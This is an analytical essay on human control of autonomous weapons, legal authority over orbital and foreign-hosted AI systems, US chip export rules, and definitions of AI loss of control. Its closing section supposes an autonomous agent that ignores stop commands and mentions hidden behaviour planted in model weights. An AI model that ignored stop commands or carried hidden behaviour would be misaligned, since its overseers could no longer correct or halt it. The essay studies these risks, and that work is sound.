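Wood's argument applies only if users act in good faith and understand the machine well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The machine must also stop learning once it is in the field. His own example of a smart thermostat would fail this condition if it kept learning after installation. He accepts that a longer gap in space or time between a weapon's release and its effect will probably require more precautions, but he denies that distance by itself removes control.

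### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a machine that meets these conditions "will-extending", because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to stop deciding for themselves. His main example is software that sorts through intelligence and recommends targets to a human analyst.

The analyst is in the loop and the software cannot fire anything, but its recommendation comes first and frames everything he considers afterwards. If he trusts the software more than himself, he will tend to approve whatever it recommends. Wood concludes that such a person has no meaningful control. A commander who plans an attack carefully and then loses contact with her weapon can therefore have more control than an analyst who approves every strike.

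Wood's distinction between extending and offloading the will explains well why a human signature is not enough, but it applies to plans as well as strikes. Suppose software proposes the area, hours and target profile for an autonomous weapon, and a tired commander signs the plan. She has offloaded her will before launch, and the weapon then extends a decision she never really made. Wood allows that some decision-support software helps people judge better, so whether a system extends or offloads the will depends partly on how people use it.

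### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a procedure for giving instructions in advance. She models it on the advance care directive, which patients began to use in the 1970s. In a directive, a patient records which treatments, such as resuscitation or tube feeding, she would want or refuse if she became unable to decide.

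An advance control directive would do the same for a machine that people cannot reach for a stated period. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also assign responsibility and specify which records the machine must keep. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive, act as the directive prescribes, and give the commander its records when contact resumes.

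Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent. A patient's directive may be invalid if her doctors gave her misleading or insufficient information. Similarly, a commander who receives only part of the relevant information is not morally responsible for the instructions she signs, because the decision is not fully her own. Courts give more weight to wishes that a patient expresses after sustained conversations with medical experts. Devitt therefore wants commanders to work through scenarios over many hours with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts.

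Devitt expects these simulations to help with machines that are too fast or too slow for people to follow. Software that counters a cyberattack may act before anyone can read a warning. An undersea surveillance vehicle may travel at a few knots for days with nothing notable happening, and the people watching it stop paying attention. In simulation, she would slow the software down and speed the vehicle up. A three-week patrol, played 126 times faster than real time, would take four hours, so commanders could go through several in a week and see where their instructions went wrong.

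Devitt suggests that logbooks could work on the same principle, skipping uneventful hours and drawing attention to changes. She describes an uncrewed surface vessel, the Ocius Bluebottle, that conducts surveillance in this way, and people take over remotely when they need to avoid a collision. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but the takeover depends on a working link. Fast simulation prepares a commander only for events that somebody thought to simulate.

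Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have been of some use to people with dementia and to elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, but she reports extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Near the end of life, decisions change rapidly with the patient's condition, and it is very hard to have conversations deep enough to cover what happens.

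She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. The restriction does make planning easier. The machine's constancy helps less, because the commander may change her own mind while the machine carries on. Medicine also has a safeguard that an undersea vehicle lacks. Doctors and a trusted relative or friend read the patient's directive at the bedside and work out what the patient would have wanted in circumstances she did not foresee.

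Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that sets out the justification and allows others to scrutinise it. She regards some uses, such as robots that search underground tunnels for trapped miners, as less controversial.

### The case for being able to intervene

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons, not only set limits on them in advance. Devitt reports that in 2021 it called for effective supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapons in time. Its main reason was that their effects are difficult to anticipate and limit.

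The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives an example of how a lawful target can stop being lawful between an order and a strike. An army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target. By the time the weapon strikes, the bus is carrying only civilians again. A tank is a military object by nature, so its status is much less likely to change. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks, warships and military radars.

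The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is immediately protected from attack, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle with no risk that such a weapon would attack that soldier.

Both proposals are limits that people set in advance, as Wood recommends. They exclude targets whose status can change quickly, which would leave fewer situations in which somebody needs to intervene. The ICRC and Wood would also reject many of the same attacks, but for different reasons. When nobody can predict what a weapon will do, the ICRC sees a loss of human control, while Wood is more likely to see a failure to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

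But limits set in advance protect people only while armies keep them strict. In a separate legal paper, ICRC (2026) warns of recent trends towards looser limits on where such weapons operate and what they may attack. Wood assumes good faith, which leaves this problem out. That assumption is fair when asking whether control is possible, but less fair when governments are deciding what to allow.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is more concerned about how these weapons affect their users. In a 2023 article, she and Neil Renic drew on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous weapons erode the moral agency of those who kill and encourage them to devalue the people they target. Their argument applies to the policy loop, where a planner approves a category of targets without having to think about any particular victim. Someone who does this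 every day may gradually stop asking whether the killing is justified.

Historical comparisons can show that people who killed by routine became numb to it, but they do not show how often this would happen to officers who write careful directives. Like those officers, a soldier who lays a mine does not know who its victim will be. Schwarz's argument also supports supervision only to a limited extent, since an operator who can veto each strike may become just as numb if she sees hundreds of recommendations a day.

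A simpler objection is that nobody can write instructions that cover every situation. Devitt quotes Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought that no model could guide a commander at all times. She also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Soldiers can abandon a plan when they see it failing, but a machine can do so only if somebody has given it a way to recognise the failure.

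### Thirty days under water

Suppose a navy sends an unarmed vehicle to watch a strait for 30 days. The vehicle stays deep and silent, with no contact, to remain hidden. Its commander has followed Devitt's procedure and signed a directive after rehearsing a hundred simulated patrols. The vehicle must stay inside a marked area, avoid a reef and keep out of a neighbouring country's waters.

On day 6, an unexpectedly strong current pushes the vehicle towards the reef. The vehicle detects the drift and corrects its course. Nobody needs to intervene, because the planners gave it a rule and the means to follow it.

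On day 11, a fishing boat sinks nearby. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people in distress. If the planners answered this question in advance, the vehicle can surface and send a distress signal. If they overlooked it, the vehicle records unusual noises and continues its patrol, even though its commander would have wanted it to help.

On day 17, the two governments settle an old dispute, and part of the patrol area becomes foreign water. Even better sensors could not detect this change, because the sea itself is the same. The commander knows that her vehicle will soon be trespassing, but she cannot call it back.

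The stakes are higher if the vehicle is armed and has orders to sink enemy warships in the area. Warships are military objects by nature, so the order complies with the ICRC's proposed restriction. But if the governments agree a ceasefire on day 17, the vehicle will still sink a warship that passes on day 20, because the ship looks and sounds as it did before.

On Wood's account, the commander may well have been in control. She knew that a ceasefire was possible, chose a 30-day mission anyway, and can fairly be held responsible for the sinking. His critics can reply that nobody could prevent an attack that her own government no longer wanted. Both points are correct. Meaningful human control requires that a human be responsible for the attack and that the attack be responsive to human reasons, and only the first requirement is still met.

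How quickly an order goes out of date depends on how often the relevant circumstances change. Suppose that each day there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that the vehicle cannot detect and that would make the commander withdraw the order. The chance that the order is out of date is about 0.04 per cent after an hour, 7 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after 30 days. In a quieter place, where the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance after 30 days is 3 per cent.

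The case for prior instructions therefore depends on people being able to foresee the changes that would make them want to stop the machine, and either rule those changes out or enable the machine to detect them. When they can, the power to intervene adds very little, because nobody would have a reason to use it. This condition is nearly met for a torpedo that runs for ten minutes towards a warship in an empty sea, but not for the armed vehicle, because no sensor can detect a ceasefire and nobody can guarantee a month without one.

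Wood could agree about the armed vehicle, since he also requires users to reasonably foresee what a machine will do. But he says a known risk is compatible with control, and he does not say how large the risk may be. He might describe using a machine with a one-in-four chance of attacking during a ceasefire as controlled but reckless, whereas his critics would call it uncontrolled. A law that required only control in Wood's sense would therefore need a second rule against recklessness.

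The navy could reduce the risk by making the permission to attack expire after a week unless the vehicle receives a short broadcast renewing it. The vehicle could listen without transmitting, as missile submarines do. The order would then never be more than a week old, and the chance that it was out of date would be at most 7 per cent. However, an opponent could stop the attacks by jamming the broadcast, as with any weapon that halts without a link.

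### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks some states had come to see the older phrase as too politicised. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the new phrase describes a measure to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war.

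Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The word "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so the phrase alone does not settle whether anyone must be able to intervene.

The experts adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to their chair, Robert in den Bosch, who spoke at a later meeting recorded by the United Nations. The report contains elements for a possible agreement but does not decide whether that agreement would be binding. During the final session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the group's description of autonomous weapons includes a weapon that selects its own targets within a class. He distinguished this from targeting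 a particular formation that the attackers have identified in advance. The description would therefore cover Wood's example of a weapon sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square on a map, although this does not make the weapon illegal.

At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. It also said that the references to human judgment and control should not be read to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. This is close to Wood's position, but other states could adopt the report without accepting Turkey's reading. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also leaves room for weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

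Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. During the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters may be lower.

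Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the conference a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, writes that supporters weakened the text through Friday night to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m., the text still called on states to "negotiate" an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

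On November 21, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group's earlier mandate was only to consider and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts may now draft a whole agreement, but states have not committed to a treaty and will decide afterwards whether to make the instrument binding.

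The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Schwarz, whom Løvold quotes, called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".

Supporters of a treaty have another route within the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a majority of CCW members, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference, which would also be open to states outside the convention. No single state could then block the start of negotiations, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to join the resulting treaty.

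## Which state has authority over an AI system outside its territory?

Any agreement reached in Geneva will need states to enforce it, and a state's power to enforce its rules normally stops at its border. Satellites are outside every state's borders, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, puts them under the authority of particular states.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to claim part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. Under Article VIII, the state that has entered a space object in its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the object while it is in space. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make, apply and enforce rules. Japan can therefore apply its law to a satellite it has registered, even when the satellite passes over Brazil, without owning any of the space it flies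 through.

"Control" in Article VIII is a legal entitlement. The United States still has it over STEREO-B, the solar probe that NASA lost.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", but lawyers usually include the state where the company is based. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage that a space object does to other states or their people. These are the states that launch the object, procure its launch, or provide the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states.

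The Liability Convention of 1972 requires a launching state to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, but for damage in space only if the state or people it is responsible for were at fault. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid three million.

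### Supervising a satellite that makes its own decisions

Article VI requires states to supervise companies. A company remains under supervision even when its software chooses a manoeuvre, because running that software is part of the activity the state authorised. No official could approve each manoeuvre of a satellite that avoids collisions by itself, so the state has to examine the software beforehand, require records of what it does, and make sure the company can still stop or redirect the satellite.

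The last of these requires a working link. SpaceX plans a constellation of orbital data centres, satellites that carry computers for work such as running AI models. David (2026) reports in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* that they would mainly communicate by laser, but that the US licence also covers radio links for backup and emergency commands. If the lasers fail, the company may still be able to carry out a regulator's order to stop by radio.

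If two satellites collide, the state making the claim has to prove fault. Software cannot be legally at fault, so the state has to show that the people who designed, tested or supervised it were. A claims commission would find it hard to assign fault for the actions of Matthias's learning rover, just as philosophers find it hard to assign responsibility for them. If the damage is on the ground, the launching state pays for it without proof of fault, whether a person or software made the decision.

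Regulators also have to consider the total number of satellites. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, Shi and Christensen (2026) point out that rules written for single satellites may not keep a huge constellation safe. If an operator disposed of 99 per cent of a million satellites, 10,000 dead ones would remain.

The most important decisions an orbital data centre makes may have nothing to do with flying, such as whether to refuse a loan or how to read a medical scan. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed SpaceX's constellation, mainly deals with radio frequencies and has no general power to judge what an AI model on board decides. Shi and Christensen describe a long-standing gap in US regulation of new kinds of space activity. In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certification process to help fill it. A company that can decline to take part is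 hardly under "continuing supervision", even though it could change its models every week after launch.

### How far orbital data centres have come

On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved up to a million satellites for SpaceX's Starmind constellation. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 per cent by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Deploying the second half in two years would require almost 700 satellites a day, so the million is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

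According to Shi and Christensen's May list, American companies planned about 1.16 million orbital data centre satellites and Chinese companies about 2,800. Very few had flown. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud had launched one demonstration satellite. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the Chinese constellation as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy.

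In its share-offering documents, SpaceX warned investors about "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". It also said that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, the rocket the plan depends on, according to *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026). Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence, but the launch figures don't depend on his opinion of SpaceX.

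Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic about the 2030s. It estimates that orbital data centres could match ground-based ones on cost if launch prices fell from about $1,500 to $100 per kilogram. It doubts that they will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030, so lawmakers probably have a few years before it matters much which state has authority over them.

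### One satellite, three states

Suppose a Japanese company launches a satellite from Japan and later sells it to an American company, which runs an AI model on it to analyse scans from a German hospital. Japan keeps the satellite on its registry, because only a launching state can register a space object and the United States had no part in the launch.

| State | Basis of its authority | Its most effective measure |
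|---|---|---|
| Japan | It launched and registered the satellite | Make rules for the satellite, and ask the United States to help enforce them |
| United States | The operating company is based there | Order the company to stop, change the model or hand over data |
| Germany | The hospital and its patients are there | Order the hospital to stop sending scans |

Japan has the clearest right under space law to legislate for the satellite but the least practical power over it, because the American company holds the command codes. If the satellite later falls on a house in Brazil, Japan has to pay as the launching state, even though the Japanese company sold it years earlier. Japan would therefore be wise to approve the sale only if the buyer agrees to indemnify it.

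American authorities can reach the company's staff, bank accounts and control room. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets them compel an American cloud provider to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored. Encryption protects the scans during upload, but a model normally has to work on decrypted data. Special hardware can hide the decrypted data from the operator's staff, but the hospital then has to trust the hardware.

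German authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (*In orbit*, 2026) ask whether processing EU residents' data on a foreign-registered satellite counts as an international transfer, which would require extra safeguards. They think the answer is uncertain and that the safeguards would be poorly suited to automated processing in orbit. In this case, the recipient is an American company. EU data protection authorities treat sending data to a recipient outside the EU as a transfer, so the transfer rules would probably apply wherever the satellite was.

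If the scans leak, the patients can claim under the GDPR, but the Liability Convention probably won't help them. As Lupi and de Sá e Frade note, its drafters had physical damage in mind, not lost data or an interrupted service. A missed tumour is harder to classify. The convention covers "impairment of health", so a patient's government might argue that a space object caused the harm and that Japan must pay without proof of fault. Japan would reply that a wrong answer sent by radio is not comparable to falling debris. No tribunal has settled the point.

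### The digital flag state

Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), by Joseph Yaffe, proposes to treat a satellite like a ship on the high seas, which is mainly subject to the law of the state where it is registered. A satellite licensed in the United States would count as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other states' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up and comes down. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that the hardware was physically isolated and that nobody had tampered with it.

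Yaffe, an executive at Aetherflux, which is entering the orbital computing business, worries that customers won't use orbital computers if the applicable law might change with every country below. A satellite 600 kilometres up crosses a thousand kilometres of ground in about two and a half minutes. Yaffe says it is unclear whether a bank's data has been exported when the satellite carrying it passes over a country under sanctions.

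This worry seems exaggerated. Satellites have carried telephone calls over other countries since the 1960s without giving those countries authority over the calls. When a group of equatorial states claimed the geostationary orbit above them in 1976, other states did not accept the claim. Yaffe's rule would confirm in writing that a country gains no authority over a system because it passes overhead. This part of the rule would do little harm.

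Giving the flag state exclusive authority would be a much bigger change. In the example, only Japanese law would apply to the German scans while they were in orbit, although neither the patients nor the operator is in Japan. It would also encourage companies to choose a lenient registry. In shipping, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. Only launching states can register a satellite, which limits the choice, but a state might qualify by procuring a launch.

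Countries partly make up for lax flag states by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. Ground stations could play the same role for satellites, because a satellite's data has to come down somewhere. A German regulator could refuse results from an orbital model if its operator would not let independent experts test it. Under Yaffe's proposal, Germany would keep this power at the ground station but lose any say over what happened to the scans before the results came down. Proof that no one had tampered with the hardware would not help, because intact hardware can still run a bad model.

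### Too little law or too many laws?

JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece by Vishal Sharma, describes orbital computers as "Legal Ghost Ships" that no regulator can board and no court can seize. It assigns supervision to the launching state, but Article VI assigns it to the "appropriate" state, which in the example is at least the United States. It is also a mistake to conclude that a company is beyond a court's reach because its server is in orbit. A judge who cannot seize the satellite can still fine the company or order its engineers to switch the satellite off.

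Sharma is right that the registering state has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law. Germany may need American help to make the American company delete scans it already holds, and the United States can refuse. Sharma proposes rules that depend on what a system does rather than where it is. The EU has partly adopted this approach, since its AI Act can apply to foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output.

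Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who advise companies on space law, come closest to saying that existing law is enough. They list many laws that may apply in orbit, from registration to cybersecurity, and advise operators to settle the remaining risks by contract. But they concede that the Liability Convention does not cover purely economic losses and that how these laws interact is largely untested.

The three-state example supports them on who has authority, since each state has a recognisable claim. It supports Sharma on enforcement, because the state with the strongest interest in the patients has to work through the hospital or ask another government for help. A treaty on cooperation between regulators would address this better than a single flag. A state's control of its market can also help with enforcement. Under a draft of the EU Space Act that Lupi and de Sá e Frade discuss, certain providers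 could supply space-based data in the EU only if it came from satellites in the EU's registry. The text was still under negotiation when they wrote in July.

Germany would be worse off if the company, the registry and the ground stations were all in one unfriendly country. It could block the connection but could do almost nothing about data it had already lost. The satellite would add little to this problem, since Germany could do just as little about an ordinary data centre in that country.

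### AI run in another country

A foreign company that rents an AI model to a hospital can change the model or switch it off. How much of the hospital's data the company's staff can read depends on the contract and the technical design. At least two governments may order the company to act, the one where it has its headquarters and the one where it has its computers.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The company acted under its own terms of service, without a court order. *Space race or space divide*, in The Space Review, describes how, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region after pressure from Washington. A customer who loses a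 service may care little whether the provider acted under its own terms or under government pressure.

The hospital can change who holds these powers by moving the computers or the model.

| Power | Foreign company, data centre abroad | Foreign company, data centre in the hospital's country | Downloaded model on the hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Company | Company, or local authorities on site | Hospital |
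| Change the model | Company | Company | Hospital |
| Read the data | Possibly company staff | Possibly company staff | Hospital |
| Compel whoever runs it | Company's home state and host state | Company's home state and the hospital's state | The hospital's state |

A local data centre puts the building and its staff under the jurisdiction of courts in the hospital's country, but the company's home state still has authority over the company. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. Local ownership would weaken the foreign state's authority, but the chips would probably still come from abroad, and often the model would too.

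Contracts don't change the powers in the table, but they make some of them expensive to use. The hospital can demand three months' notice before the model changes, the right to audit it, and compensation for an interruption. These terms work well against a careless supplier but badly against a government, because a court will rarely make a company break its own country's law to honour a contract. Compensation paid a year later also doesn't help the hospital get scans read during the interruption.

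Downloading the model changes more, because anyone with suitable computers and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. The developer cannot switch off a copy that runs without an outside connection, and the hospital can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. But the hospital's staff must also secure the model and find its faults, and they will know little about how the developer trained it. Any flaw or hidden behaviour the developer put in the model comes with the copy. The developer may also stop publishing new versions.

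Computer hardware is a further constraint. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. The hospital would need at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model, and more memory to process scans. Very few countries can make such chips, so even an independent hospital depends on another country's exports.

### Reaching a distant computer through its chips

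The United States has used this dependence to reach computers abroad. For years it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to opinions from 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security held that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud.

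The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this opening on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details.

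"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster.

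Suppose a Malaysian company rents 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese AI developer. The chips' total processing performance is 15.8 million, so the rule applies, although the owner, customer and computers are all outside the United States. If the company splits the chips between two sites that work as a single system, their totals still count together. Two unconnected sites with 500 chips each might stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the bureau adds up the figures.

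The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If the Malaysian company bought them for local customers and took on the Chinese developer two years later, it would need a licence then, and so might a later owner. The chips remain under American control even when built into a foreign-made server. Data centres that already provided such services have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

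The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. Malaysia may see it differently, since another government is deciding which customers a Malaysian business can serve on Malaysian soil. The bureau also says it will consider measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia keeps its territorial jurisdiction, but it could lose its supply of chips if it uses that jurisdiction to protect the Chinese contract.

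American officials' main threat under the rule is to withhold the next shipment. They cannot use the rule to switch off a machine in Kuala Lumpur. Like the East India companies' threat of dismissal, the threat deters only while the future supply is worth more than the forbidden business. A data centre that planned to close in a year, or that could get good enough chips elsewhere, might take the risk. The rule has been in force for about two weeks, so nobody can yet say how often companies will comply.

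The same rule removes an earlier licence category for certain AI model weights. The United States is tightening controls on hardware while dropping a planned control on some software, which is much easier to copy.

The chip rule's reach in orbit is less clear. The bureau's text covers data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Under long-standing American export rules, launching an item into space is none of these. An American company that launched chips from Florida and rented them to a Chinese customer might therefore not need this licence. Washington could still regulate the company directly, because its owners and control room would be on American territory.

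### Independence and its price

The Space Review's article argues that poorer countries should not rely on buying access to other countries' orbital data centres, because a powerful state can cut them off in any future conflict. The imagery case and the chip rule both support this. Under the chip rule, Chinese customers may lose rented computers because of a decision their government had no part in. If a cutoff would stop a country's hospitals and tax offices from working, a threat from the supplier's home state could be enough to change that country's policy.

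Advocates of national AI sovereignty also care about accountability. Patients can vote against a minister who approves a bad model, but not against a foreign company's board. This is a good argument for keeping the decision at home, but it doesn't show that the computers must be there too. A country that relies on a foreign model can still forbid its use, demand tests, or choose a rival, though it cannot make the foreign company keep supplying it.

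Full independence is expensive and probably unattainable for most countries. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. A government that built one to escape foreign suppliers would therefore spend about two-thirds of the money on equipment that most countries have to import. It might also end up with a worse model, which would miss more patients' diagnoses. A domestic system is also not safer for everyone, since people whose government spies on them may prefer a computer that it cannot seize.

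One possible compromise is to build a system only when the expected loss from relying on a foreign service exceeds the extra cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of hospitals would pay €5 million a year more for its own system than for a foreign service, and that losing the service would cost €1 million a day for the 60 days needed to replace it. If the chance of losing it is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is €1.2 million a year and the foreign service is cheaper. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is €6 million and the hospitals should build their own system.

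But suppose they could keep a smaller downloaded model ready for €0.5 million a year and switch to it within five days. Even with a 10 per cent chance of losing the service, the backup and the expected loss would total €1 million a year. This assumes that the smaller model is good enough and that the hospitals already have the chips to run it. Chips would be hard to buy in a crisis, when every other customer would be trying to buy them too.

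The calculation leaves out the political harm of being open to threats, which is a reason to spend more on independence than the calculation alone would justify. It also shows why one policy for all AI makes little sense. A tourist office could use a foreign model to translate its leaflets for years without a substitute, but an emergency department needs a substitute that its own doctors have practised using.

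## How is control over a distant AI system lost, and who notices?

An emergency department can lose access to a foreign AI model and still control its own work if it has practised with a substitute. The company abroad still runs the model and could restore the service the next day. Safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean something more serious, though they disagree about how serious it has to be.

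The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts from many countries published in February, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announces a brief with a broader definition. The panel, 40 experts working under a UN mandate, includes any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If an agent ignores stop commands for an hour but its owners can simply cut the power, that is a loss of control only under the panel's definition.

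The Safety Report's 2025 edition counted control as lost only when there was "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The later wording also covers a loss that people know how to reverse, but only by making severe sacrifices.

### Whose loss, and for how long?

A machine's owners can lose control of it while somebody else controls it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it, so one group can control a situation that another group has lost control of. Losses of control also differ in how long they last.

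| | Temporary | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| The operators lose control and someone else has it | An intruder sends commands until the owners shut him out | An army captures an enemy drone and flies it |
| Nobody has control | The satellite Galaxy 15, April to December 2010 | The solar probe STEREO-B |

Intelsat lost command of its Galaxy 15 satellite in April 2010. It drifted past other satellites in geostationary orbit with its transmitter still on, and their operators had to work around possible interference. In December its battery ran down, its electronics restarted, and it began accepting commands again.

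When people lose control of a distant system, they often can't tell at the time whether they can regain it. NASA regained contact with the STEREO-B spacecraft after almost 23 months, then lost it again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plan for responding to catastrophes on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", but responders may have to spend a great deal before they find out which it is.

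How long a loss lasts is also a poor guide to how bad it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 scheme that grades losses by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" is minor and easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss is severe but easy to interrupt, and a "strict" loss is severe and hard to interrupt. STEREO-B fits none of the three, because its loss is permanent but harms almost nobody. For people in a machine's path, the important question is whether those responsible can still correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm.

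### The timing condition

People keep control in this sense only if

*t*notice + *t*decide + *t*send + *t*act < *t*harm.

Time is measured from the moment something goes wrong. The first term lasts until a responsible person knows about the problem, so it includes the time the signal takes to travel from the machine. The other terms are the time to choose a response, the time for the command to arrive and the time for it to take effect. The right-hand side is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. The condition for steering round a hazard, *T* > 2*d* + *h* + *w*, is a special case in which operators look at each picture as soon as it arrives and the command takes effect as soon as it reaches the machine.

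Suppose a robotic plant on Mars is storing oxygen for a crew's flight home. A seal fails, and after 40 minutes the tank will hold too little for the flight. The plant's instruments take one minute to raise an alarm. With Mars at its average distance, the alarm takes 12.5 minutes to reach Earth, where an engineer needs one minute to read it and five to choose which valve to close. The command takes another 12.5 minutes to arrive, and the valve takes one minute to close. The leak therefore stops after 33 minutes, seven minutes before the tank would hold too little.

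When Mars is at its farthest, the same steps take almost 53 minutes. Better staff would not solve this, because the signals alone take more than 44 minutes. The engineers lose control of such a leak whenever Mars is more than about 288 million kilometres away and regain it when the planet comes closer, even though the plant and the team have not changed.

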